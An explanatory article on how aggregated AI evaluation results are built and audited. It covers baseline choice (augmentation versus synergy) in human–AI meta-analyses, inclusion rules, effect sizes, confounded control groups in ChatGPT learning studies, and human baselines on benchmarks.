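# Auditing aggregated AI evaluation results: study inclusion, baselines and effect sizes

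## How many evaluations become one number

An aggregated result is one number that summarises many evaluations. An evaluation is any test of what an AI system can do or of what people do with its help. Examples include an experiment in which doctors diagnose cases with and without a chatbot, a set of programming problems with an automatic marker, and a few hundred attempts to get a model to do something it should refuse. Most evaluations are small and many disagree, so people who want a general answer turn to a number that combines dozens or hundreds of them. Once that number appears in an abstract, a press release or a news report, it is a headline finding, and readers usually can't see the choices behind it.

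Those choices can determine the headline. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread around their mean). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. Either "AI improves human work" or "Human–AI teams lose to their best member" would be a fair headline for the paper.

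### Four forms of aggregate

Both figures in *AutoAnalysis* are pooled estimates. A pooled estimate is a weighted average of the effects found in separate studies, and it is produced by a meta-analysis, which statistically combines those studies' results.

A benchmark index gives each AI model one score, computed from its results on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that, in version 5.0.1, averages nine evaluations and gives equal weight to four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Version 4.3 used different categories, with 30% of the weight on agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), 30% on general ability, and 20% each on coding and scientific reasoning. A model's score can therefore change between versions of the index even if the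 model stays the same. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on 41 benchmarks and has no fixed category weights. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that have taken more than one, and a model scores higher for doing well on the hard ones.

To make a trend line, analysts plot each model's score against its release date and fit a line. The headline result is the slope or a claim that the slope has changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method of Epoch's index, proposes putting models and benchmarks on a single scale so that a sudden acceleration in capabilities should become visible. Each point on such a line is already an aggregate, so a choice made in building the index can affect the slope.

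The overall failure rate is the simplest to calculate, as failures divided by attempts, but it depends on someone's decision about what counts as a failure. In *ReproBridge* (2026), AI models attempted 1,029 tasks that involved reproducing numerical results from machine-learning research. A second AI system then checked every attempt whose numbers matched and could reject the match as invalid. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, working from the code as originally released, matched the numbers on 961 tasks. OpenAI's Codex rejected 43 of those matches, which gives a failure rate of 10.8%, while Claude as the checker rejected none, which gives 6.6%. The paper's main comparison held with either checker, as every model did better with cleaned-up research materials than with the raw release.

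### From the question to the headline

Meta-analysts have written down their procedure in great detail, which makes it a good guide to the steps that the other forms share. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviews of medical evidence, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn reviewers not to start with the calculation, because a pooled result can be very misleading if they have not first settled the question, the rules for admitting studies, the search, the data to collect and the comparisons to make.

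The question determines the baseline, which is what researchers compare the AI system, or the person using it, against. Two baselines matter most in research on people and AI. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than a person alone. Synergy is a harder standard because the person with AI must do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

The next step is to search for studies and apply an inclusion rule, the stated conditions that a study, task, benchmark or model must meet to enter the aggregate. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents carry out most of the review. The search began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews, and following citations in both directions yielded 15,495. Screening titles and abstracts left 2,403, and reading the full texts left 420 papers, under 3% of the records. To be included, a paper had to report an original experiment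 with human participants and generative AI, measure the performance of people alone and of people with AI, give enough statistics to compute an effect, and appear in English in a peer-reviewed venue. It did not have to test the AI alone, so only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons are relevant to synergy. Two years earlier, the same researchers used a stricter rule in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It required measurements of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and 74 of 5,126 papers qualified. Benchmark indices also have inclusion rules. For example, Epoch AI scores a model only once it has results on at least four benchmarks.

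A person or a program then copies the numbers from each paper: the mean score in each condition, its standard deviation and the number of participants. Some papers don't report these numbers. When results appeared only in a graph, Vaccaro and colleagues wrote to the paper's authors for their 2024 analysis, and if they got no answer, they measured the plotted points with software. A copying mistake can distort the result. Deeks and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who enters a standard error (the uncertainty of a mean, which shrinks as a study grows) in place of the standard deviation, which makes the study look far more precise than it was.

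The copied numbers are not yet comparable because experiments use different measures, such as the number of correct diagnoses, the time taken to complete a task, or judges' grades for essays. An effect size expresses each difference from the baseline on a common scale, commonly by dividing it by a standard deviation. Hedges' g, which Vaccaro and colleagues used in both of their meta-analyses, also corrects for small samples. For measures where lower is better, such as completion times and error rates, they reversed the sign so that a positive number always meant better performance.

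Reviewers then average the results, usually giving more weight to studies with more precise results. What the average means depends on heterogeneity, which is the variation in true effects between studies, beyond the differences that chance produces when each study samples a limited number of people. If an AI tool helps novices a great deal and slows experts down, a review that mixes experiments on both may find a mild benefit that neither group would experience. Because these differences are real, adding more studies does not remove them, and an average over many settings can be a poor forecast for a particular one.

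Publication bias arises because studies with favourable or statistically significant results are published more often than studies without them. Even a flawless search of the published literature can therefore return a sample that overstates the effect. An inclusion rule that requires peer review, like the one in *AutoAnalysis*, excludes studies that journals rejected or researchers never submitted. Statistical checks for this bias are indirect. The common ones look for small studies with unusually large effects, but Brini and Leung (2026) point out in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* that this pattern can have other causes, such as weaker methods in small studies or participants who really did benefit more.

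The last step is reporting, which includes choosing which number to put first. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues produced a pooled estimate of +0.64 for people working with AI compared with people alone, and −0.23 compared with the better of the person and the AI. Its abstract gives the −0.23 and leaves the +0.64 to the results section. That choice is defensible because the primary question was synergy, which the second comparison measures. But a reader who stops at the abstract will not learn that AI helped people by a fair margin in the same experiments.

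### Three trials

An invented example shows how much can depend on these steps. Three trials each report the percentage accuracy of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The averages below are unweighted means, which are easy to check by hand, but a real meta-analysis would weight the trials.

| Trial | Human alone | AI alone | Both together | Gain over human alone | Gain over the better of the two | Standard deviation | Gain over the better, in standard deviations |
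|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 72 | +12 | +2 | 10 | +0.20 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 84 | +4 | +4 | 20 | +0.20 |
| C | 55 | 90 | 75 | +20 | −15 | 40 | −0.375 |
| Mean | | | | +12 | −3 | | +0.01 |

People working with the AI score 12 points higher on average than people alone, but 3 points lower than the better of people alone and the AI alone. The gain becomes a loss only because of trial C, where people scored 55 alone and 75 with the AI, but the AI alone would have scored 90.

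If the inclusion rule excludes trial C, perhaps because it was a preprint, the mean of the two remaining trials against the same strict baseline is +3. If we instead keep all three trials and divide each difference by that trial's standard deviation, the mean is about +0.01. The 15-point loss in trial C shrinks to −0.375 because scores on that test varied widely, while the 2-point gain in trial A, where scores were close together, becomes +0.20.

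Each change turned the −3 into a positive number without altering any scores, but the changes are not equally impressive. Standardising gave a mean of +0.01 standard deviations, which amounts to no effect, and even that required a spread of 40 points in trial C, which is extreme for a percentage score. With a spread of 30, the mean would have stayed slightly below zero. For the change of baseline, both figures are correct, but +12 is relevant to whether people should want the tool, and −3 to whether anyone who could have the AI work alone should pair it with a person.

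Dropping trial C deserves the most suspicion. Deeks and colleagues say that excluding studies because of their results is generally unwise, and that another reason is easy to find because nearly every study differs from the rest in at least one respect. A rule against preprints is respectable if the reviewers wrote it down before they saw trial C's result, but it deserves much less trust if they adopted it afterwards.

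Real experiments produce numbers like these. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. The combination therefore gained 14 points over people alone but lost 4 against the AI, which was the better of the two. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. The gain is 9 points by either baseline, because people alone were also the better of the two.

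The invented example exaggerates the influence of a single study, because any one of its three trials can tip the mean. Vaccaro and colleagues had 370 effect sizes, and when they left out each effect size, experiment and paper in turn, the estimate for synergy moved only between −0.28 and −0.19, and the estimate for augmentation between 0.61 and 0.66. Including many effect sizes protects an average against a single odd study but not against a change of baseline, which moved the estimate for the same body of experiments from −0.23 (synergy) to +0.64 (augmentation).

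### What an audit checks

An audit is an independent check of an aggregated result. The auditor re-reads the sources, recomputes the number or varies the choices that led to it. The vocabulary for such checks has long been muddled. *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), from the Center for Open Science, distinguishes three terms. Reproduction repeats the same analysis on the same data, a robustness check applies other justifiable analyses to the same data, and replication tests the same question on independent data. An auditor reproduces results and checks their robustness, but does not run new experiments to replicate them.

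In the three-trial example, an auditor who repeats the calculation will confirm the −3. Checking the original report of trial C will show whether the combined score of 75 was copied correctly. Trying the other baseline, inclusion rule and scale will show how much the −3 depends on each. None of these checks can show whether the people in trial C would score 75 again if someone repeated the trial next year.

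The value of a clean result depends greatly on which of these checks the auditor carried out. In *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tried to recompute 121 meta-analyses, nearly all on health. They came within 10% of the original in 104 cases, and no recomputed result would have changed the conclusion. This tested only the arithmetic, because they took the figures as the reviews gave them and did not verify them against the primary studies. In *Reproducibility of individual effect sizes in meta-analyses in psychology*, Maassen, van Assen and colleagues (2020) went back to the primary studies and could not reproduce 224 of 500 effect sizes, mostly because the meta-analyses had not explained how the effect sizes had been selected and computed. Even so, the effect on the overall results was modest, with small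 discrepancies in 13 of 33 meta-analyses.

Varying a choice can also leave a finding largely unchanged. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026) revisits 78 studies of medical AI that combines several types of data. An earlier review had recorded the best-scoring combined model in each study, while the new rule used the model each study had designated. The share of studies showing a gain fell from 92.3% to 88.5%, a net difference of three studies.

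An audit cannot resolve every doubt about an average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) checks whether participants in the 2024 meta-analysis's experiments found out if their answers were right. Without that feedback, people have little chance to learn when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, and the paper suggests that the negative average may reflect experimental design more than what people and AI could achieve together. An auditor can sort the existing experiments by whether they gave feedback, but testing whether feedback causes synergy requires experiments that assign some participants to receive it and others to go without.

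## Choosing the baseline

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the published version of the meta-analysis, gives two estimates for human-AI combinations from the same 106 experiments. The estimate is +0.64 against people alone, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.53 to 0.74. Against the better of people and AI, it is −0.23, with an interval of −0.39 to −0.07. Neither interval includes zero, so there is statistical support for reporting either a gain or a loss, depending on the baseline.

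The two estimates are 0.87 apart. Vaccaro and colleagues tried several other changes to the analysis, and none shifted an estimate by nearly that much. Grouping effects by paper instead of by experiment gave −0.25 against the stricter baseline and 0.60 against the other. With the stricter baseline, leaving out 11 outliers gave −0.24, and leaving out the effect sizes they had to estimate gave −0.18.

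The names of the two comparisons also affected the message. In the preprint, Vaccaro and colleagues called the 0.64 evidence of "weak synergy". A reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour objected that synergy implies a benefit to both parties, and that Google, Word and Photoshop also help people do better without anyone calling it synergy (*Peer Review Information*). Vaccaro and colleagues then renamed it "human augmentation". Someone who read only the preprint could have reported that people and AI achieve weak synergy. The wording of the published paper no longer suggests this, although the data are the same.

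The press release from MIT Sloan (2024), the authors' business school, used neither pooled number in its opening. It reported that combinations often fell short on decision-making tasks but showed "much potential" on creative ones. The claim about decision tasks is well supported, since the estimate against the stricter baseline was −0.27 and its interval was entirely below zero. The claim about creative tasks rests on 34 effect sizes, with a pooled estimate of +0.19 and an interval from −0.09 to 0.48. The data show that combinations did better on creative tasks than on decision tasks, but not whether they beat their better member on creative tasks.

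### Why the stricter baseline is hard to beat

Suppose a person and an AI system answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI gets 90 right and the person 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, both will be right on 63 questions and both wrong on 3. They will disagree on the other 34, where the AI will be right 27 times and the person 7 times.

If the person now sees the AI's answers and settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, they will get about 17 of the 34 right, for a total of about 80. That is 10 points better than the person alone and 10 points worse than the AI alone, even though the person has contributed no judgement. The person can therefore reach augmentation just by accepting the AI's advice some of the time. Synergy requires them to get more than 27 of the 34 disagreements right, which means recognising some of the 7 cases where the AI is wrong without rejecting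 as many of the 27 where it is right.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, generalise this bookkeeping. For each case they record whether the person's own judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were right, which gives eight possible patterns. If the final decision always follows the person and the AI when they agree, only their disagreements affect the comparison. The combination then beats the AI alone if the person overrules it rightly more often than wrongly. It beats the person alone if they give up a wrong judgement for right advice more often than they give up a right judgement for wrong advice. Augmentation requires only the second condition, while synergy requires both.

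The first condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because a stronger AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. People may also stop looking for errors. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that a large AI advantage discourages people from correcting the AI, which they call a dominance trap. They also found that synergy is still possible when people tend to accept AI advice too readily, as long as the person and the AI tend to err on different cases.

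The same arithmetic applies to the experiment on fake hotel reviews and birds. On the reviews, where the AI alone scored 73% and the combination 69%, people spoiled four more correct AI answers per 100 than they rescued wrong ones. On the birds, with an equally accurate AI, rescues outnumbered spoiled answers by 17 per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. That is a hypothesis, but their whole collection of experiments fits it:

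| Experiments | Against people alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger alone | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| People stronger alone | same comparison as in the next column | +0.46 |

The middle row shows both the larger gain and the larger loss. When the AI is much better than the person, the person can gain a lot by relying on it, but the combination can also lose a lot when the person doesn't. When people are better than the AI, they are the stricter baseline, so the two comparisons are the same.

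The overall −0.23 therefore depends heavily on the mix of experiments. The actual model is more complicated, but a simple weighted mean of −0.54 and +0.46 illustrates this. To produce −0.23, the experiments with a stronger AI would need about 69% of the weight, while an even mix would give −0.04. Researchers who choose tasks at which AI excels will tend to find a worse result against the stricter baseline and a better one against people alone. A reviewer of the first draft similarly predicted that as AI improves, the combination will rarely outperform it on average, but added that this would not mean the end of collaboration.

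### Noise in the better of two averages

A statistical objection to the stricter baseline is that it is too high on average, which makes the combination look worse than it is. The analyst doesn't know which of the two is really better in a given experiment, so they take the higher of two measured averages, each with some error. That higher average is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate.

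The size of this bias is easy to work out under simple assumptions. Let δ be the true difference between the person and the AI, let τ be the standard error of the measured difference, and let the errors follow the normal curve. The expected excess in the baseline is then

τ · φ(δ/τ) − δ · Φ(−δ/τ),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With 50 participants in each condition and scores measured in standard deviations, τ is 0.2. If the person and the AI are truly equal, the excess is 0.08. A true difference of 0.2 brings it down to about 0.02, and with a difference of 0.4 it all but disappears, because the analyst will nearly always pick the right one.

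The bias does lower the estimate. In the worst case, with every experiment of that size and every pair evenly matched, correcting for it would move the average from −0.23 to about −0.15, and the upper end of the interval would just reach zero. The bias would be larger in very small experiments. With 10 participants per condition, the excess for an evenly matched pair is 0.18. But the pairs were not all evenly matched. The loss of 0.54 where the AI was stronger is too large for this bias to explain, and the gain of 0.46 where people were stronger appeared despite it. Noise probably did not create the average loss, though it may have exaggerated it a little.

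An auditor with the raw data could remove the problem by using half the observations to decide which partner is better and the other half to measure the gap. It is simpler to compare the combination with the AI alone in every experiment, even where the human did better, because the auditor then doesn't have to pick the better partner. *AutoAnalysis* includes this as a secondary comparison.

### The same comparison two years later

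*AutoAnalysis*, which Vaccaro and colleagues released in October 2026, shares almost no studies with its predecessor but shows the same pattern. Its estimates are +0.53 against people alone (0.45 to 0.61) and −0.35 against the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.52 to −0.18). The change from the predecessor's −0.23 to −0.35 is not good evidence of a decline, since the two intervals overlap for most of their length.

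In 2024, all 370 effect sizes contributed to both estimates, so only the baseline changed between them. In *AutoAnalysis*, the 0.53 draws on all 451 experiments, but the −0.35 draws on only 54 of them, which supply 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes. Researchers who test the AI alone may be those who expect it to do well, and their experiments may differ in other ways too, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. The difference between the two estimates therefore reflects a change of studies as well as a change of baseline. To separate these effects, an auditor would compute the gain over people alone in just those 54 experiments and compare it with the −0.35.

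The loss against the stricter baseline is more sensitive to outliers than the gain over people alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed the experiments that their model flagged as outliers, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20, while the gain fell from 0.53 to 0.45. Both kept their sign, but a good part of the loss of "a third of a standard deviation" comes from 8 unusual experiments.

Some experiments suggest how a human–AI combination might beat the higher baseline. In most of the 2024 collection, the AI gave advice on the whole decision and the person made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the job to each in advance, and the interval around their average of +0.22 is so wide (−0.42 to 0.87) that we can conclude almost nothing from it. *AutoAnalysis* has more experiments of this kind and finds greater synergy where there was some division of labour (p =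 0.031). That test was one of many and the p-value is uncorrected, so the result is a lead for new experiments. Another possible lead is feedback, since *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* found tentatively higher synergy in the 2024 experiments that gave it.

### Matching the baseline to the decision

A hospital that must by law have a doctor sign every diagnosis cannot use the AI alone, so the loss of 0.23 is not relevant to its decision. It needs to know whether doctors do better with the tool than without it. A company that sorts customer messages, however, could leave the whole job to software. If its employees do better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone, the company is paying for work that makes the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most people have a free choice like the company's in mind when they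 talk about the potential of combining humans and AI, since they would just use the better of the two if the combination did not outperform both.

Much of the public discussion omits the baseline. An article from MIT Sloan quotes the remark that many people would have expected the combination of humans and AI to be better, "but it was statistically significantly worse". The combination was worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. It was better than humans alone, so a manager who takes the remark as a comparison with employees working without AI will get the direction of the effect wrong.

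Neither baseline accounts for rare but serious mistakes, which the reviewer who predicted that combinations would fall behind considered the main reason to keep people involved. The reviewer argued that hospitals and courts want a person in the loop because of the unusual case, and that an error rate of 1% or even 0.1% can cripple a software system. For example, an AI might make 3 errors in 100 cases, one of them 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, while the same AI with a person checking makes 5 errors, all ordinary. Accuracy falls from 97% to 95%, which a meta-analysis of accuracy would record as a loss, but total harm falls from 102 units to 5.

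In their reply in the Nature Human Behaviour review file, Vaccaro and colleagues proposed performance measures that include the expected cost of each kind of error, and added that the comparison with people alone is also appropriate in such settings. The first proposal answers the objection, but the second doesn't really, because average accuracy ignores how serious each error is, whichever baseline is used. Comparing with people alone is appropriate only in the sense that a hospital that has already ruled out using the AI alone has no use for a baseline that includes it.

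There are also jobs that neither a person nor an AI can do alone. The 2024 collection required a score for each alone, so it could not include experiments on these jobs, and the −0.23 does not apply to them.

### What the control group did

A researcher who uses "people alone" as the baseline still has to decide what those people do while the others use AI. Education researchers have argued over this since long before chatbots. In 1983 Richard Clark argued that a medium, such as television or a computer, does not itself affect how much students learn, and that the apparent gains usually come from better teaching methods introduced along with it. Robert Kozma replied in 1991 that a medium can make certain methods possible, and that the right combination of the two does affect learning. Both wanted experiments that could separate the effects of the medium from those of the method.

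Two meta-analyses published in 2025 extended the dispute to ChatGPT. *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, by Deng and colleagues, pooled 62 studies and reported an overall effect of g = 0.70. Wang and Fan pooled 51 studies and reported g = 0.87 for learning performance. The journal retracted their paper in April 2026. Taken at face value, either number would make a general-purpose chatbot more effective than intelligent tutoring systems, which are built for teaching. In a commentary on the first paper, Weidlich and colleagues (2025) set three minimum conditions for a causal claim: a precise description of what the ChatGPT group did, a meaningful control condition, and a test that measures learning.

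*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) measures how common it is for studies to fail such conditions, which examples in a commentary cannot show. The team, which included Weidlich, went back to the original studies behind both meta-analyses and examined 63 comparisons from the first and 46 from the second. Many studies appear in both meta-analyses, so the two sets of results are not independent.

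For each comparison, they asked whether the ChatGPT group and the control group had the same kinds of teaching, the same amount of practice on the kind of task in the final test, and the same time to learn. They were fairly lenient about teaching. If ChatGPT gave feedback, the control group only had to receive some form of feedback, and features unique to ChatGPT, such as replies to a student's own questions, did not count as a mismatch. One study that passed had students discuss an image-processing technique with either ChatGPT or a teacher trained in the same style of dialogue. A study would fail if one group could look up help while solving problems and the other had none, because any difference in results could then come from ChatGPT or simply from having help.

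In an early round of coding on 31 comparisons, independent coders agreed only 60% of the time. The team dropped two categories, including whether the content of the lessons matched, which they found too hard to judge when a chatbot's output depends on what each student types. In the main rounds, two people coded every comparison, agreed a little over 80% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Agreement was lower on some individual categories, so the exact counts may be somewhat off.

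| Feature | Deng and colleagues: same / different / unclear | Wang and Fan: same / different / unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching methods | 11 / 19 / 33 | 4 / 17 / 25 |
| Practice for the test | 14 / 6 / 28 | 15 / 4 / 17 |
| Learning time | 21 / 4 / 38 | 16 / 2 / 28 |

(The row on practice covers only the comparisons with a direct test of learning. The row on time counts "likely" the same as the same, and "likely" different as different.)

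In the first meta-analysis, 11 of the 63 comparisons had matched teaching methods. Of the 19 that clearly did not, 18 gave the advantage to the ChatGPT group. All six clear mismatches in practice also favoured the ChatGPT group. These imbalances suggest that the control groups were one source of inflation in the effect sizes.

In almost every cell group, though, the third number is the largest. Many papers called the control condition something like "traditional instruction" without describing it further. In the first meta-analysis, 20 of the 63 comparisons gave no usable description of what the control group did. The number of comparisons that match on all three features is 6 if every unclear case counts as a failure and 43 if every unclear case counts as a match. For the second meta-analysis, the range is from 3 to 29 out of 46. Someone would have to treat missing information as proof of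 a fault to report that 90% of the studies were confounded, or as proof of quality to report that two-thirds were fine.

Another problem was that some ChatGPT groups could use ChatGPT during the final test. This happened in 7 of the 48 comparisons with a direct measure of performance in the first meta-analysis, and in 8 of 36 in the second. In one study of translation students, one group translated the test passage with ChatGPT and the other by hand. That is a good experiment on augmentation, since it shows how people perform with the tool, but it doesn't show what the students had learned. Pooling it with studies that tested students without the tool averages two different effects.

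Lawson and colleagues then examined the 41 comparisons in the first meta-analysis that had a real test of learning. The ChatGPT group did significantly better in 27 of them. One of those 27 matched on all three features, 11 did not match on at least one, and 15 were unclear. Only one other comparison among the 41 matched on all three, and its control group did better. In the second meta-analysis, 2 of the 18 wins for ChatGPT came from fully matched comparisons.

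An auditor can't tell from these numbers whether the gains came from the mismatches. To show that they did, the matched studies would need to have smaller effects than the others, and there are hardly any matched studies. Among the nine comparisons in the first meta-analysis with no significant difference, two were clearly mismatched, seven were unclear and none matched, which is not very different from the pattern among the wins. Lawson and colleagues make the same reservation, and they did not recompute the pooled effect. Their results don't change the 0.70 as an average of what the studies reported, but they remove most of the grounds for attributing it to ChatGPT.

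### The case for ordinary practice

A tightly matched control group can hide a tool's practical benefit. Suppose that ChatGPT helps students mainly because it can comment on every draft at any hour, which no school can pay a teacher to do. An experiment that gives the control group equally frequent comments from a trained teacher may find no difference. That result would be a fair test of whether ChatGPT's comments are better than a teacher's, but it would mislead a head teacher who is considering the tool, because the school cannot provide teacher comments that often.

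Such a person needs a comparison with whatever the students would otherwise get. Lawson and colleagues accept this. They write that a study can properly compare one whole teaching package with another, as long as its conclusion is about the package and does not credit any single part of it. They also concede that their rule on learning time could hide a real advantage if ChatGPT lets students learn the same material faster.

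Kozma's position has some force here. If a technology makes a good method affordable, taking the method out of the comparison takes out much of the technology's value. But Clark's position is also useful in practice. A school that learns that the feedback produced the benefit might get the same benefit from a cheaper program, or from having students comment on one another's drafts.

A study that uses ordinary practice as its baseline still has to describe that practice. A class with weekly written feedback and a class with none are both "traditional", and an effect measured against one is weak evidence about a school that resembles the other. The studies in the two meta-analyses don't meet even this more permissive standard, because they leave dozens of control groups undescribed. Averaging over those groups produces an effect relative to a typical classroom that nobody can identify. Even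 if ordinary practice is an acceptable baseline, a test taken with ChatGPT doesn't show that students learned more.

### Human baselines on benchmarks

When a benchmark report compares a model with "humans", the baseline is again a particular group of people under particular conditions. The 2024 meta-analysis included experiments on doctors, students and crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks). Swapping one group for another can reverse the result. An AI that outperforms crowdworkers at reading X-rays may do worse than radiologists, which would move it from the table's row with the large loss to the row with the gain. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so the choice of people also affects the comparison with people alone.

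Even the same group of people can give different human baselines, depending on how their answers are combined. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles designed to be easier for people than for AI. The people who took it averaged 60%, but each task was solved by at least two people. The human baseline can therefore be either 60%, the average score, or 100%, the share of tasks that at least two people solved. A model that scored 80% would be well above the first baseline and well below the second.

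The higher figure depends on how many people try each task. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of solving any puzzle, independently of everyone else. If three people try each puzzle, at least two will succeed on about 65% of the puzzles. With ten people per puzzle, that rises to 99.8%, although no individual is any better at solving them. Real puzzles differ in difficulty, so the rise would be slower. If a benchmark's designers keep only the tasks that at least two people have solved, the group scores 100% by construction.

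The higher figure is still useful because it shows that every puzzle is within human reach, which matters to anyone checking whether a model's failures come from impossible or faulty questions. But it is a poor guide to what one person would score. The comparison is also uneven if the model gets one try at each puzzle while the human side gets credit for the best few of many people. A fair comparison with the group would give the model as many independent attempts as there were people and count a puzzle as solved when two of them succeed.

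## Deciding which studies count

Once reviewers have settled the baseline, they have to decide which experiments to average. They choose the search terms, databases, date range and language, and decide whether to require peer review, which numbers a paper must report and which outcomes count. Each choice, however routine it seems, excludes some kinds of results more often than others.

### From search terms to outcomes

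For their 2024 meta-analysis of people working with AI, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for abstracts that contained all four of these kinds of term: one for people (such as "expert" or "participant"), one for AI ("machine learning"), one for collaboration ("assist" or "help") and one for an experiment ("user study"). An abstract about doctors using "a decision-support algorithm" doesn't match, even if the algorithm is a machine-learning model. Search terms therefore tend to exclude research from older or neighbouring fields that use other names for the same thing. Vaccaro and colleagues also followed citations to and from the papers they accepted, which recovers some of this research.

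Auditors can estimate how many eligible papers a search missed by checking a random sample of the papers it didn't return. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test large language models, searched titles for words such as "LLM", "GPT" and "Claude". It then sampled 9,379 of the 132,899 papers on related topics that the search hadn't returned, and found that 336 of them (3.6%) belonged in the audit. That rate implies about 4,800 missing papers across the whole pool, which means the search caught about 60% of the eligible papers on those topics. The missing papers were more likely than those the search found to name plain "ChatGPT" as the model they tested, and less likely to name GPT-4.

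The choice of database decides whether a reviewer sees preprints, conference papers or work from a particular discipline. Technical limits can also leave out records. Gringras and Salahshoor's first retrieval from the OpenAlex catalogue stopped at 76,940 records because of a cap on rows. Without the cap, they retrieved another 35,363, nearly a third of the final total. Paywalls then block access to some of the papers that a search finds. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of only 4,766 of the 18,574 papers they included. Half of those 4,766 were medical papers, a larger share than among the papers they couldn't read in full.

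Date limits are meant to keep a review current, but they usually apply to a study's publication date rather than the age of the AI it tested. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) included only papers published after December 2022, but five of its twelve effect sizes come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and its earliest experiments date from 2021.

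Dates may also matter for the best-known result on human–AI combinations. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they kept only studies from 2022 and 2023. If so, the average loss of 0.23 would depend on the older half of the collection. Vaccaro and colleagues' published article confirms that synergy varied with the year of publication (p = 0.015), but gives no pooled estimate for 2022–23 alone.

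Even if the account is right, "no overall effect" is a weaker claim than "the loss disappeared". The published interval extends 0.16 either side of −0.23. Halving the number of experiments would widen it by a factor of about 1.4, to roughly 0.23 either side, so a subset with fewer than half the experiments could give an interval that includes zero even if its average were still −0.23. The data are public, so an auditor could check this by rerunning the model on those two years and looking at both the average and the interval.

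All three teams accepted only papers in English. How this filter changes a result is hard to predict, because nobody has computed the effects in the papers it removes. Gringras and Salahshoor suspect that gaps in their coverage are most common in regions with little access to the best models. The participants in the persuasion review's studies also came mostly from online panels in the United States, so its result is weak evidence of how well AI persuades people elsewhere.

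A peer-review requirement excludes unpublished studies and also the newest results, since review takes months. Vaccaro and colleagues had such a requirement in 2024. Hölbling and colleagues admitted preprints because the field moves quickly, then repeated the analysis with only peer-reviewed studies and reached the same conclusion. Any review that admits preprints can run this check with little extra work, though the check can't be very sensitive with only seven studies.

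The rule on required data excludes studies that don't report enough of it. Eleven studies met all of Hölbling and colleagues' other conditions, but four lacked the statistics needed to calculate an effect size. The reviewers asked the original researchers for more information but did not get enough, so they excluded those four, more than a third of the otherwise eligible studies.

For a test of synergy, papers must also report how the AI performs alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the few performance experiments on generative AI tended to omit this. Only about 10% of the effect sizes they collected came from tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, while about 85% came from choices between fixed options. Since the choice tasks showed the loss, this reporting requirement probably helped make the overall average negative.

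The last filter is the outcome each study measured. Vaccaro and colleagues required a quantitative measure of performance, so they excluded interviews and studies of whether people liked the tool. Hölbling and colleagues took one outcome from each experiment, preferring the one closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. In two experiments on pro-vaccination messages, the only usable outcome was how persuasive readers thought the messages were, which can overstate how many readers changed their minds.

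### Experiments without feedback

An inclusion rule can only select from the experiments that researchers have chosen to run. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger and colleagues recoded all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis to see whether participants had a chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice, and participants never found out whether their answers were right. Only 10 papers gave such feedback in any condition, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

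The reanalysis uses a different statistical model from the original to estimate synergy, so its estimates are easier to compare with one another than with the published −0.23. Each credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the model is right.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Estimate of synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
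| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

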